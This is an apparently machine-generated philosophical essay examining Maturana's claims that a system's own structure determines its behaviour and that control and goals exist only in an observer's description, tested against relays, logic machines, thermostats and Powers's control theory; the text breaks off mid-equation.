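# Structure-determinism and structural coupling: can a system's behaviour be explained by its own organisation rather than by outside instruction or control?

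## What Maturana claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Structure-determinism is the thesis that a system's own make-up determines whatever happens in it, and that outside events only trigger its changes. For example, the same afternoon of sun darkens pale skin and bleaches a dyed curtain because skin and dye are made differently. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used much the same pair of examples to introduce the study of machines in general. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana (1928–2021) went much further, applying the thesis to cells, brains and everything else with parts. He concluded that words such as instruction, control and goal describe comparisons an observer makes, not what a mechanism does.

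Maturana had studied the frog's visual system before turning to the question of what a living thing is. Francisco Varela (1946–2001), his student and later his collaborator, developed much of the theory with him in the early 1970s. Varela later wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, which launched enactivism, the school in cognitive science that explains mind by the activity of self-maintaining organisms in their surroundings. Enactivists kept some of Maturana's ideas and rejected others, especially his ideas about goals.

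### The vocabulary

The theory rests on a distinction between organisation and structure. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) defined organisation as the relations between components that make a thing a member of its class, and structure as the actual components and relations of one particular thing. A chair's organisation is the set of relations between seat, back and legs that makes it a chair. Its structure is the particular pieces of oak, the screws and how they are joined. Sawing two centimetres off every leg changes the structure but not the organisation. Breaking the chair up for firewood destroys its organisation, which Maturana called disintegration.

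The medium of a system is everything outside it with which it can interact. A trout's medium includes the water, the gravel, the insects on the surface and the heron. A perturbation is an outside event that triggers a change in the system without destroying it, such as a passing shadow that makes the trout dart away. If the heron kills the trout, that is a destructive interaction. The terminology was never quite consistent. Whitaker (1998), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a lexicon of the theory, notes that after about 1985 Maturana often wrote "medium" where "environment" would have worked.

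An observer is a person who distinguishes a thing from its background and describes both. Someone who says that a bacterium is swimming towards sugar is looking at both the bacterium and the sugar. Inside the bacterium there are only molecules reacting with their neighbours. Much of Maturana's argument depends on keeping descriptions of a system in its surroundings separate from descriptions of what happens inside it.

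Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "to produce", is Maturana's word for the organisation of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components which keep the network going, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes enzymes and a membrane, which it uses to make more enzymes and membrane. Maturana and Varela called a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself, as a car factory does. Structure-determinism applies far more widely than autopoiesis. A chair is structure-determined in Maturana's sense although it produces nothing, so a discovery about what distinguishes living cells is not by itself evidence for or against structure-determinism.

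A network is operationally closed if every process in it depends on, and leads to, other processes in the same network. Varela's 1979 definition, which Whitaker reproduces under the name organisational closure, does not require the system to make its own parts, so a system can be closed without being autopoietic. Maturana's standard example was the nervous system, in which a change in the activity of some neurons always changes the activity of others. This chain continues through the muscles and the world outside. When the hand moves, the eye registers the movement and neurons change again. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, described living systems as closed with respect to their states but open with respect to their materials. A cell takes in food and expels waste, but until it dies, every state it passes through is a state of self-production.

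### What a structure fixes

In a structure-determined system, the structure at each moment determines every change, whatever triggers it. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana wrote that such a system can undergo only two kinds of change: changes of state, which leave its organisation intact, and disintegration. An outside agent triggers the change, but the agent's properties do not specify what the change will be. The structure also determines which properties an agent must have to affect the system. In *Cognition*, which uses the term "structure-specified system", Maturana wrote that the outside agent "only selects" the change that follows.

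Ten years later Maturana restated the thesis in "Ontology of Observing", an essay in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988). He applied it to all composite things, living or not, and put its negative half most bluntly: "nothing external to them can specify what happens in them". An instructive interaction would be one in which an outside agent specified the resulting state, and Maturana held that there are none.

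In the 1978 account, a thing's structure determines three domains of possibility. The 1988 essay lists four, because Maturana separated the ways a thing can break from the outside conditions that can break it. An incandescent lamp illustrates all four.

| Domain | What belongs to it | In the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of state | Changes the system can undergo while it remains what it is | The filament heats, glows and cools |
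| Disintegrations | Changes that would end it | The filament melts through; the glass shatters |
| Perturbations | Outside conditions that can trigger a change of state | Ordinary mains voltage; a cold draught |
| Destructive interactions | Outside conditions that can trigger disintegration | A large surge; a hammer |

The voltage that lights a household lamp burns out a torch bulb, so whether 230 volts is a perturbation or a destructive interaction depends on the lamp. The domains also change as the structure changes. A filament thins with use, so an old lamp may burn out in a surge that a new one would survive.

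In the essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, Maturana argues that a system's structure determines what it can encounter, but that nobody can predict from the structure alone what it will encounter, because meetings with independent things are coincidences. The course of a system's changes therefore depends on the order in which events reach it. Maturana compares this to a boat adrift without rudder or oars, whose path arises moment by moment from the boat, the wind and the waves together. On this view, the path has no alternatives, even when an observer lacks the detail to compute it. Maturana thus accepts that the outside makes a difference to what happens, and disputes only what kind of difference it makes.

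### Structural coupling

Structural coupling is Maturana's account of how a system comes to fit its surroundings without instruction from them. In *Biology of Language*, he starts with a plastic system and distinguishes interactions that change only the relations between its components from those that change the components themselves. He called a system that can undergo the second kind of change "second-order plastic". A muscle that lifts a suitcase shortens for a few seconds and then returns to its former length, which is a passing change of state. Months of lifting thicken the fibres, which is a lasting change in the components, and afterwards the same suitcase affects the muscle differently.

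A plastic system exists in a medium whose structure recurs, so it encounters similar events repeatedly. Its structure permits many paths of change, and the sequence of events selects one. Because the system is plastic, that path includes changes to its components, and each encounter alters how it responds to the next. Maturana wrote that the outcome may be a structure with which the system can keep operating in that medium without disintegrating. His definition does not guarantee this outcome, since the system can also disintegrate along the way, and on his account the process is not directed toward a fit.

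Maturana illustrated the selection with bone. Bone contains thin plates that the body continually lays down and reabsorbs. New plates lie in no particular relation to the load on the bone, but the body preferentially reabsorbs plates that are not under stress, so after enough turnover the remaining plates follow the lines of stress. Maturana's source was a personal communication from the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

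If the medium is also plastic, the coupling runs in both directions, and lasting changes in each system perturb the other. A leather shoe and the foot inside it, for example, gradually reshape each other. In this account, past interactions affect a system's present behaviour only through the lasting changes they made to it. Wearing the shoe explains how the foot got its calluses, but the foot's present structure, calluses included, determines how it walks.

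In 1988 Maturana used "structural coupling" much more broadly, as a synonym for adaptation, meaning any correspondence with the medium in which a thing keeps its identity. He compared a system in its medium to a tightrope walker, who changes shape at every step and stays up as long as they keep their balance. In this sense everything, even a granite boulder, is structurally coupled for as long as it exists, so no experiment could find an uncoupled system. The 1978 definition is more useful to an experimenter because it requires a plastic system and a history of repeated interactions, and one can ask whether such a history produced the fit in a particular case.

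### The notation and Ashby's machine

Most of the dispute fits into one line:

s' = F(s, e)

Here s is the system's present state, e is the outside event, s' is the next state, and F is the system's rule for getting s' from s and e. Maturana's "structure at a given moment" covers both F and s.

The form goes back to Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1960) devoted a chapter to the idea, *The State-determined System*. In a 1961 definition that appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine*, Ashby called a machine a "state-determined system", one in which the present state determines the next. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine with Input* covers systems that receive outside input, in which the input and the internal state together determine the next internal state. Maturana at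 first used the same phrase. According to a footnote in *Biology of Language*, he called structure-determined systems "state-determined systems" in 1975.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a small machine with four states, here labelled A to D, and a three-position switch that someone outside the machine can set. Each entry gives the next state.

| Switch | From A | From B | From C | From D |
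|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | C | D | D | B |
| Position 2 | B | A | D | C |
| Position 3 | D | C | D | B |

When the machine is in state C, it goes to D whatever the switch position, but from state A each position leads to a different state. The machine's structure fixes all twelve entries, in the sense that they all belong to the machine. Yet a person who knows that the machine is in A and controls the switch can choose whether it goes to B, C or D. Much of the dispute over Maturana is about whether that person specifies the result or merely triggers it.

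Ashby was emphatic that a change from one state to another differs from a change in the machine's way of behaving, which in the table is a move from one row to another. Learning and growth look like changes in the way of behaving that come about from within, and they seem to call for an F that rewrites itself. They do not. Cosma Shalizi's notes, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, summarise Ashby's reply of 1962: a rule that depends on the current state is just a different rule, and an unchanging one. One can therefore keep F fixed and split the state into a quick part x and a slow part w:

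x' = f(x, w, e)

w' = g(x, w, e)

In the muscle, x would be its present length and w the thickness of its fibres. A passing change alters only x, while a lasting change alters w, so that the same event can later have a different result even when x is the same. Structural coupling in the 1978 sense is a history of changes in w that leaves the system able to keep operating in its medium.

This works only if s includes enough variables. Ashby described a pendulum 40 centimetres long, drawn aside to 30° and released. After a quarter of a second it is at 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 24° on the other side. But if it is released from rest at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. The same angle has two different successors, so the angle alone is not a state. Including the angular velocity removes the contradiction. Ashby concluded that investigators vary their list of variables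 until each state has only one successor, and that scientists do not study lists for which this never happens. Calling a system state-determined therefore partly reports a discovery about it and partly reflects a choice of variables.

Ashby allowed for chance by treating a probability as the variable. In roulette, for example, nobody can predict the next colour, but the chance of red stays at about a half. Maturana was stricter, and regarded chance in scientific models as a way to calculate with systems that nobody can observe in detail. The rest of the theory does not depend on this stricter view, since F could instead give a probability for each next state.

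Ashby and Maturana hardly differ on how the machinery works, but they disagree about the words used to describe it. Ashby introduced the machine with input through two examples, a crane that a driver controls and a muscle that a nerve controls. Maturana considered machines of the same kind and concluded that control does not occur in them. The equation alone is not enough to decide who is right.

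### Three readings of the claim

Maturana's statements mix three claims of very different strength. Evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another, and each needs its own test.

1. **Every outside influence works through the system's structure.** In the notation, e never yields s' by itself, only together with s and F. A physical counterexample is hard even to imagine. A seal leaves its image in wax only because the wax is soft, and the same seal leaves nothing on granite. The doubt about this reading is whether it says enough to be interesting, so the test is whether researchers who take it seriously find things that others miss, for example in experiments on perception in frogs.

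2. **The outside specifies nothing about the result.** This is much stronger. It fits Ashby's machine in state C and, on any ordinary sense of "specify", fails for the same machine in state A. Maturana's own wording strains against it, since an event that selects one path out of several has settled something about the outcome. The test is to hold s steady, vary e in small steps and see how closely s' follows. Embryos and antibodies allow experiments of roughly that kind.

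3. **Control and goals exist only in an observer's description.** Maturana's ground for this was that a whole cannot act as one of its own parts. The reading does not follow from either of the others. A heating system works through its own structure from end to end, and one can still unscrew the thermostat from the wall. To test it, one has to open the system and look for a distinct part that changes how the rest works when conditions change, then remove that part and see whether the regulation stops.

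## The argument that nothing outside can instruct a system

Maturana gave three arguments that instructive interactions never happen. One starts from what composite things consist of, one from how observers tell systems apart, and one from what science can explain. He needed them to support the strong claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result. The weaker claim, that every outside influence works through the system's structure, hardly needs an argument, and people can easily mistake a proof of it for a proof of the strong claim.

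### Three machines

The arguments cover every system, so one counterexample is enough to refute them. Each machine below has a state s and receives an input e at each step, both either 0 or 1. The ignoring machine changes state at every step whatever the input (s' = 1 − s). The copying machine copies its input (s' = e). The exclusive-or machine goes to 1 if its input and present state differ, and to 0 if they match. The last three columns give the next state, s'.

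| Input | Present state | Ignoring machine | Copying machine | Exclusive-or machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three machines are structure-determined, because the entries in each column depend on how the machine works and the input cannot alter them. All three also have real examples. A warning beacon with a disconnected switch keeps flashing whatever anyone does to the switch. In a relay, an electromagnet pulls a metal arm down against a spring, so the arm is down while current flows and up when it doesn't. A retractable ballpoint pen is an exclusive-or machine, since a click extends the tip if it was in and retracts it if it was out.

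Anyone can lower the relay's arm by switching on the current. A person in the dark cannot be sure that one click will bring out the pen's tip, but someone who can see the pen can choose whether the tip ends up in or out.

The current seems to specify the relay's state, which is what Maturana meant by an instructive interaction. Anyone arguing that nothing outside can instruct a system would have to show why the current does not specify that state.

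### Changes in the whole are changes in the parts

The argument from components runs as follows:

1. A change in a composite thing is a change in its components or in the relations between them.
2. The properties and relations of the components fix how they change.
3. Therefore the thing's own structure specifies every change in it, and nothing outside does.

Both premises hold for the relay. The arm moves because the core becomes magnetic when current flows and because the spring gives way. With a wooden core or a much stiffer spring, the arm would stay where it was. These parts determine that the arm is down when current flows and up when it doesn't. But the arm's position at noon also depends on whether somebody has switched on the current.

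The argument therefore uses "fix" in two senses. In the premise, the parts fix what would happen under each input, but in the conclusion they fix what does happen, with the input left out. Maturana's definition of an interaction does not support leaving it out. In that definition, things change their relative position "through the interplay of their properties", so the properties of the outside thing contribute to the result.

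### Instructable systems would all look the same

Maturana's next argument, also from *Biology of Language*, is more ingenious:

1. An instructable system takes on whatever state the perturbation specifies.
2. All instructable systems would therefore take on the same state under the same perturbation.
3. No observer could then tell them apart.
4. Observers do tell systems apart, because systems take on different states under the same perturbation.
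5. Therefore the systems that observers distinguish are not instructable.

The argument has some merit, because a system that took its whole state from outside at every step would have no history of its own. If two machines copy their input into their state, and one starts in state 0 and the other in state 1, a single shared input leaves them in the same state, with no trace of how they started. But two retractable pens, one open and one closed, stay different however often someone clicks both, because every click reverses both.

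The conclusion still does not follow. If the copying machine and the exclusive-or machine both start in state 1 and receive an input of 1, the copying machine stays in state 1 and the exclusive-or machine goes to state 0, so an observer can tell them apart. This proves only that they are not both instructable, because the copying machine still takes whatever state its input specifies.

Nor do two instructable systems have to be indistinguishable. A system can have one variable, u, that copies its input and another, v, that follows a rule of its own:

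u' = e

v' = G(v)

Two memory registers, the small stores in which a computer holds data, can differ in whether they keep their contents when the power goes off. If an engineer writes 01100001 to both, both hold it, but after the engineer switches the power off and on again, only one still does. The registers have responded differently to the same perturbation, so an observer can distinguish them by Maturana's own test, even though the engineer decided what both held before the power went off.

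A defender could answer that a truly instructable system would have all its variables set from outside. That preserves the inference that such systems would be indistinguishable, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that nothing takes its entire state from outside, which people who speak of instructing a computer or a soldier never denied.

### Science can explain only structure-determined systems

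The last argument depends on Maturana's account of scientific method, which has four steps. The scientist observes a phenomenon, proposes a deterministic system that would generate it, works out something else that the system would do, and looks to see whether it happens. The argument is then:

1. To explain something scientifically is to propose a deterministic system that would generate it.
2. A system open to instruction would not be a system of that kind.
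3. Therefore science can deal only with systems that are not open to instruction.

The relay casts doubt on the second premise. An investigator who sees the arm move can propose that current magnetises the core, work out how weak a current would fail to overcome the spring, and test that prediction. This is a complete mechanical explanation, and it explains how the arm comes to follow the current.

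In *Cognition*, Maturana defended the premise by comparing a scientist faced with instructable systems to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold. The scientist's measuring instruments would specify the structure of whatever they touched. This would be a difficulty if every measurement changed the system being measured, but a system can be instructable through one channel and readable through another. For example, anyone can look at a relay's arm without sending current through its coil.

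Even if the premise were true, the argument would establish only a claim about science, and Maturana needed a claim about the world. Kenny's introduction to the theory, *Life, The Multiverse And Everything* (2014), quotes the claim as "It is constitutive for science that we can handle only structure-determined systems". A constitutive rule defines an activity. For example, the rules of chess keep each bishop on squares of one colour, and nobody could discover this by examining bishops. A rule about what counts as an explanation may be a good rule, but it is not evidence that the things it excludes do not exist. The astronomer Arthur Eddington made the same point with the example of a fish expert who used a net of two-inch mesh and concluded that no sea creature is shorter than two inches.

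Readers disagree about whether Maturana was describing things or prescribing how to describe them. *The Third Epistemology*, a critical article in the *American Journal of Family Therapy*, finds a major contradiction in structure determinism that prevents a consistent view of what exists and how people know it. It proposes dropping the idea of structure and making change central. Dougall (2000), in *Reconstructing Maturana*, also admits puzzles and inconsistencies, but attributes them largely to difficulties of method and tries to use Aristotle to dissolve them while keeping the theory of autopoiesis intact.

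*The Philosophical Nature of Maturana's Theory of Perception* replies to realist critics, who took Maturana to hold that reality itself depends on the mind. It interprets the theory as being about the limits of knowledge, and Maturana as accepting a "substratum" underlying what observers know. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of idealism. But if the theory is about what observers can know, then "there are no instructive interactions" is a restriction on their descriptions, and it is hard to see how it could count against an engineer's finding that the arm follows the current.

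### Villalobos's defence of determinism

Villalobos (2014), in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, defended determinism on more modest terms. The thesis treats it as an assumption that may or may not be true of the world, and argues that it is the safer assumption for anyone who wants to study living things as ordinary natural systems. Villalobos divides it into three principles:

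- **Configurational determinism:** each physical variable has only one value at a time. If a thermometer gives a range of 33 to 36 degrees, people conclude that the thermometer is imprecise. They do not conclude that the object has several temperatures at once.
- **Evolutionary determinism:** the same conditions, in the system and in its surroundings, always lead to the same sequence of states, as a rewound videotape shows the same film again.
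- **Structural determinism:** Maturana's own thesis, that nothing outside a system specifies what happens in it.

The case for them rests mainly on everyday experience. Villalobos observes that people regard breaches of determinism, such as a witch turning a prince into a frog, as magic, and that even people who believe in magic consider it exceptional. Quantum physics is the obvious objection, but Villalobos replies that physicists have more than ten interpretations of it, some of them incompatible, so it gives people who study living things no settled reason to abandon determinism.

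This is a fair defence of the first two principles, but Maturana's principle does not follow from them. Evolutionary determinism, as Villalobos states it, includes the surroundings among the conditions that must be the same, and the copying machine satisfies it. One can be a determinist about everything and still hold that the current determines the position of the relay's arm, so determinism is not the main point in dispute. Chance would make instruction harder, because a relay that sometimes stuck at random would follow its input less closely.

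Villalobos illustrates the structural principle with a laptop. A finger presses the power button and the laptop turns on. A few minutes later the same finger presses it in the same way and the laptop turns off. After six years the button does nothing, and the owner absurdly has a doctor examine the finger. The example is persuasive because a power button is an exclusive-or machine, so the press alone doesn't determine what happens. With a text editor open, however, the output of the laptop's keyboard depends on which key is pressed: K produces a k and J produces a j.

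Many systems combine these kinds of behaviour. William Powers, who repaired control systems during the Second World War, described a motorised gun in the American Society for Cybernetics workbook that also carried Maturana's 1988 essay. A person who pushes down on the barrel cannot visibly move it, because the motor opposes the slightest deviation, so the gun is close to an ignoring machine with respect to the push. But an operator can swing the barrel anywhere by turning a small knob with two fingers, which makes the gun a copying machine with respect to the knob. Whether a system is instructable therefore depends on which variable and which channel are being considered.

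### What it takes to be a cause

Maturana contrasted triggering with specifying but gave experimenters no test to tell them apart. The philosopher James Woodward supplied a test for the broader notion of a cause, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this interventionist account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, in at least some circumstances. An intervention is a change that can affect the second variable only through the first. The position of a barometer's needle is correlated with rain but does not cause it, because pushing the needle towards "storm" does not bring rain.

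For these machines, the test is whether changing the input e changes the next state s'. In the ignoring machine it does not, so the input is not a cause of the next state. In the copying machine, changing the input changes the next state but changing the present state does not, so the input is a cause and the present state is not. This is nearly the opposite of what Maturana's language suggests. In the exclusive-or machine, both are causes. The wiring is a cause in every machine, since rewiring any of them could give different results.

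A defender can accept all this, because a trigger is a kind of cause. But causes differ in how precisely they determine their effects. Any flame hot enough will set off a firework, and a hotter flame does not give a different colour. The word "trigger" suits the flame but not a key on a keyboard, since each key produces its own letter. The difference is a matter of degree and can be measured in bits.

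### "It copies only because someone built it to"

A defender's best reply is that the register copies its input only because its makers built it to. A small change in the wiring would turn it into an inverter, and the same voltage would store a 0 instead of a 1. Similarly, a prompt has its effect on a language model only because of the model's training.

This reply preserves the claim that every outside influence works through the system's structure. It also raises the good question of how a system that follows its input closely came to do so. The register does so because engineers designed it that way. An organism that tracks some feature of its surroundings will do so because of a history of selection, growth or learning, and Maturana introduced structural coupling to describe such histories.

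But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result. The wiring of a finished register is the same whether it holds 0 or 1, so the input, not the wiring, explains why it holds 1.

A defender might insist that an input specifies a state only if it would produce that state in anything. Villalobos comes close to this by offering Midas as the example of a truly instructive agent, because his touch turned apples, water and his own daughter to gold regardless of what they were made of. By this standard there are no instructive interactions, but nobody claims that there are. An engineer who says that a program instructs a computer does not mean that it would have the same effect on every object.

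The word "information" raises a similar problem. Maturana held that to describe an interaction as a transfer of information is "at best, metaphorical". Mingers and Standing (2018), in *What is Information?*, argue that signs carry information whether or not anyone observes them. The number of rings in a tree trunk, for example, matches the tree's age even if nobody counts them. This is a serious objection to treating all talk of information as metaphor. It does not count against structure-determinism itself, because what a person does on seeing the rings still depends on the person, and someone who knows nothing about trees will not learn the tree's age from them. Mingers and Standing also hold that false information is not information at all, so their theory cannot explain everything a register does, since a register stores false entries in exactly the same way as true ones.

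### Is what remains trivial?

Without the strong claim, the rest of the argument may be true but trivial, since everyone knows that a key opens only the locks it fits. Mingers (1991), in *The Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela*, mostly an exposition of the theory, half concedes the point and calls it "really an obvious situation of which we tend to lose sight". Mingers's example is a desktop computer. Tapping the monitor does nothing, and the same keystroke has quite different effects depending on the computer's current state. People say that a keystroke saves a file, and they notice how much this depends on the software and their experience with it only when they have to learn a new system.

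An obvious truth is worth stating if people reason as though it were false, and Powers argued that behaviourist psychologists did so for decades. They expected regular outside influences to produce regular behaviour, but responses were so irregular that they often needed hundreds of trials or subjects to find a pattern. Anyone who took seriously that an animal is in a different state each time it meets the same stimulus would have expected this. Powers opposed behaviourism, though, and behaviourists did attend to some internal conditions, such as how long an animal had gone without food.

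Memory is a subtler case. Villalobos retells Ashby's story of a visitor who sees a dog rush to a corner and cringe as a car goes past. The owner explains that a car ran over the dog six months earlier. The explanation is useful, but the accident can affect the dog now only through a lasting change it caused.

Ashby made the point with a machine of two connected parts, A and B, which receive the same input. B changes when a certain input arrives, and this alters how A responds to the next input. An observer who can see only A can predict its behaviour by keeping a record of past inputs, and may conclude that the machine has a memory. An observer who can see both parts needs only their present states and the present input. Both observers predict equally well, but only the second can explain how the machine works.

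Ashby and Villalobos go too far in concluding that memory is something an observer invokes to make up for not seeing the whole system. An investigator who opens the machine and finds that B holds a trace of the earlier input has found the memory. The principle was still useful because it led the investigator to look for a lasting change inside the machine.

Mingers also overstates the case by comparing the belief that the environment caused us to become adapted to it with the belief that treetops caused the development of giraffes. The second belief may well be correct by Woodward's test. If giraffes would have had shorter necks had trees been lower, then treetops helped cause their long necks without instructing the change.

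Looking inside the system for causes can also mislead. Villalobos quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on what biologists do when a condition produces an effect on some occasions but not on others. They assume that another factor is involved and look for it, and Jaynes credits this reasoning with the discovery of most enzymes, vitamins and viruses. This is a strong argument for assuming determinism, but the missing factor was often not in the organism's own structure, since vitamins come largely from food and viruses arrive from outside the body.

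Where to look first for a fault depends on which variable has gone wrong. Examining the finger is absurd when Villalobos's laptop will not start, but if the screen shows "teh" instead of "the", the writer's fingers are the first thing to suspect, before the keyboard.

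## The argument that control and goals are an observer's descriptions

Maturana denied that control takes place inside any system, even a house with a thermostat. He accepted that the house stays warm, but argued that "control" describes a relation that an outside observer draws between the warm house and the workings of its heating, and that nothing in those workings corresponds to the word. The main argument takes up a single paragraph of his 1988 essay for the American Society for Cybernetics. It does not rely on the claim that outside agents never instruct a system, so it has to be tested separately.

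### The whole and its parts

The argument runs as follows:

1. An observer can treat a composite thing either as a single whole with its own properties or as a set of interacting components.
2. The whole and the components belong to separate domains, because the interactions of the components produce the whole.
3. The whole therefore cannot act as one of its own components, and no component can act in place of the whole.
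4. Everything that happens inside the thing consists of components interacting in the present.
5. "Regulation" and "control" relate the whole to its components.
6. Therefore these words name nothing that happens inside the thing, only a relation between two of the observer's descriptions.

A football team shows what is right about this argument. The team can win the league, which no player can do alone, but it cannot play in goal, because that is something an individual player does. If the left back runs back to defend, she does so because she saw the attacker or heard a shout, not because the team acted on her as a separate cause.

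Maturana had already stated the second premise in 1978, in *Biology of Language*, where he held that only an observer who deals separately with a system and with its components can connect the two domains. His example of a proper mechanistic explanation was that a body's weight is the sum of its components' weights. The example is awkward because the same scales can weigh a gate and one of its hinges, so the two domains are not always as separate as he claimed. But the third step requires only that a system is not one of its own components, which is still true of the gate.

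Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, defend this part of the argument by calling it a category mistake to say that a whole acts directly on its own parts. If "the whole" means the parts in their actual arrangement, then a full description of each part already includes its place in that arrangement, and adding a separate effect of the arrangement explains nothing more. Varela had described the mutual influence between a cell's boundary and its chemistry as one between a whole and its parts. Bich and Arnellos accept the influence but describe it as some parts of the cell acting on others, because the membrane affects molecules that do not belong to it.

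That correction also shows that the fifth step of Maturana's argument does not follow from the first four, which do not rule out one component controlling another. The goalkeeper cannot be the team, but she can shout instructions to the left back. Similarly, an engineer who says that a thermostat controls a heater is talking about two components, neither of which is the whole heating system.

A defender could reply that people assume the whole without noticing, because they say the thermostat controls the heater only when they have in mind a house that is supposed to stay warm. This reply depends on the idea of purpose, which Maturana and Varela had attacked separately.

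### Doing without purpose

Biologists use "teleonomy" for the apparent purposefulness of living things, which seem to carry out a built-in plan although no vital force guides them. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, argued that we can understand what a living thing is without this notion. Their essay first appeared in Chile in 1972.

The argument starts from the point that a machine's organisation determines only how its components are related and how they interact. The machine's states then follow as each set of conditions arises. An observer who uses the machine sees it in a wider setting and calls the output that matters there its purpose. In much the same way, an observer who speaks of "function" chooses a component and a larger entity, and treats some state of the larger entity as the goal that the component serves.

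Only someone who has both states in mind can explain an earlier state by a later one. When a gardener says that a bud swells in order to flower, the flower does not yet exist and so cannot act on the bud. Maturana and Varela concluded that living things are "purposeless systems", though they allowed that talk of purpose is a convenient shorthand. They likewise held that an embryo is complete at every moment, and that only an observer sees it as an unfinished adult.

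This is a sound argument against the future causing the present, but it does not rule out a system having a part that represents a future state now. One of Maturana's examples shows the difference. In *Biology of Cognition*, the other essay in the book, two groups of thirteen workers each build a house. The first group has a leader with plans and pictures of the finished building. The second has no leader, and each worker has a copy of the same book, which only gives instructions for what to do in a given position relative to the others. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems resemble the second group, whose house exists as a house only for an onlooker.

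The example shows why one should not assume a plan behind every orderly result. But the difference between the groups does not depend on the observer, since anyone can check the books for a drawing of a house. If someone erases a window from the leader's drawing, the first group will build a house without that window, whereas the second group has no drawing to change. Whether a system contains a representation of its goal is therefore a fact about the system, and it can vary from one system to another.

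Maturana and Varela used the vocabulary of control themselves. One page after calling living things purposeless, they wrote that an autopoietic machine maintains its organisation "through the control of the variables that can be displaced by perturbations". They also allowed an analyst to treat a cell's regulatory mechanisms as sub-machines with inputs and outputs, but warned that these sub-machines need not be components of the autopoietic system. The flat denial of 1988 therefore went further than the earlier view.

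### The pilot and the boat

*Biology of Cognition* also contains the theory's best-known illustration. A pilot lands a plane in complete darkness by instruments alone. The pilot, who has only kept the readings within certain limits, is bewildered when friends offer congratulations on a perfect landing. Maturana argued that an organism is in the same position. Its muscles and other effectors just keep the states of its sensory surfaces constant, and only an observer describes this as acting on the surroundings.

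The story shows that a system can produce a result without containing any description of it. But Maturana wrote that the pilot functions "only as a controller" of the values on the instruments, so the pilot is still controlling something, even if only the friends describe the result as a landing. The readings are also useful only because the instruments respond to conditions outside. If the altimeter were stuck at 300 metres, the pilot could see the correct reading and still fly into a hillside.

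Maturana used a drifting boat to illustrate a course without alternatives. In the 1988 essay, he also argues that living things drift as the boat does, so "aim, goal, purpose, or intention" play no part in how they live.

However, a ship on autopilot is just as deterministic as a drifting boat, so the fact that a vessel could not have taken another course does not show that it is drifting. Changing the wind can distinguish the two. If the wind blows from the west instead of the south, the drifting boat ends up somewhere else, but the autopilot adjusts the rudder and the ship reaches the same harbour.

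William Powers made much the same objection in "An Outline of Control Theory", which appeared in the same workbook as Maturana's essay. Maturana found no control in any organism, but Powers wrote that all living systems control what happens to them rather than leave their fates to "wind, tide, erosion, and entropy". The American Society for Cybernetics printed the workbook for a conference at Felton, California, in October 1988, and the organisers expected everyone to read its papers before arriving.

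### A thermostat with numbers

Suppose that every ten minutes a room loses a twentieth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. An electric heater adds 2 degrees in the same time when on. A thermostat set to 20 °C checks the room every ten minutes. It turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

When it is 0 °C outdoors, the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on. Every ten minutes it gains 2 degrees and loses about 1, so after twenty minutes it is at 21 and the heater goes off. Twenty minutes later it is back at 19, so the heater runs half the time.

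A timer that runs the heater for ten minutes in every twenty would also keep the room near 20 degrees that day. The two devices give different results only when the weather changes:

| Outdoors | Heater on, with timer | Room, with timer | Heater on, with thermostat | Room, with thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 50% of the time | about 10 °C | about 75% of the time | about 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 50% | about 20 °C | 50% | about 20 °C |
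| 10 °C | 50% | about 30 °C | about 25% | about 20 °C |

With the timer, the heating is the same in all weather, so the room gets warmer or colder as the temperature outside changes. With the thermostat, the heating varies with the weather, and the room stays within about 2 degrees of 20 °C. If someone turns the dial down to 16 °C on the 0 °C day, the heater runs for about 40% of the time and the room settles near 16 °C.

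Most of these facts don't depend on an observer. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact, and turning the dial changes the temperature at which this happens. The set point is therefore a physical setting of the device, and the thermostat keeps switching when nobody is home. The table records how the room would behave in each kind of weather. Someone has to compile it, because it compares three different days, but the behaviour it records doesn't depend on anyone's description, any more than sugar's ability to dissolve in tea does.

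Other facts about the thermostat depend on people. Whether 20 degrees is the right temperature depends on who lives in the house. If the mechanism slips and the thermostat holds the room at 30, the occupants will call it broken, although it controls the temperature as well as before. People also choose where to draw the boundary of the system, such as whether to include the person who turns the dial. Saying that the house keeps itself warm is imprecise in the way Maturana objected to, since the house is not an extra component that operates the heater.

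### Powers's reference signal

Powers described a machine that compares an actual state with a desired one. A defender of Maturana might say that control involves such comparisons and that only observers make them. Powers began with a stationary engineer whose job is to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch by turning a valve wheel. At 328 the engineer turns the wheel one way, and at 326 the other. The gauge shows only the present pressure, so the engineer has to remember the desired pressure, which the production manager can change by telephone.

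To automate this job, the designers had to build the right reading into the machine as a voltage, which Powers called the reference signal. At one volt for every 10 pounds, it would be 32.7 volts. A circuit called a comparator subtracts the sensor's voltage from the reference signal, and the difference drives a motor that turns the valve. The reference signal, the sensor's voltage and the comparator are all physically present in the machine.

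A simplified version of the loop takes two equations. Let p be the sensor signal, r the reference signal, d the disturbance from outside, o the system's output and G its sensitivity to error:

o = G(r − p)

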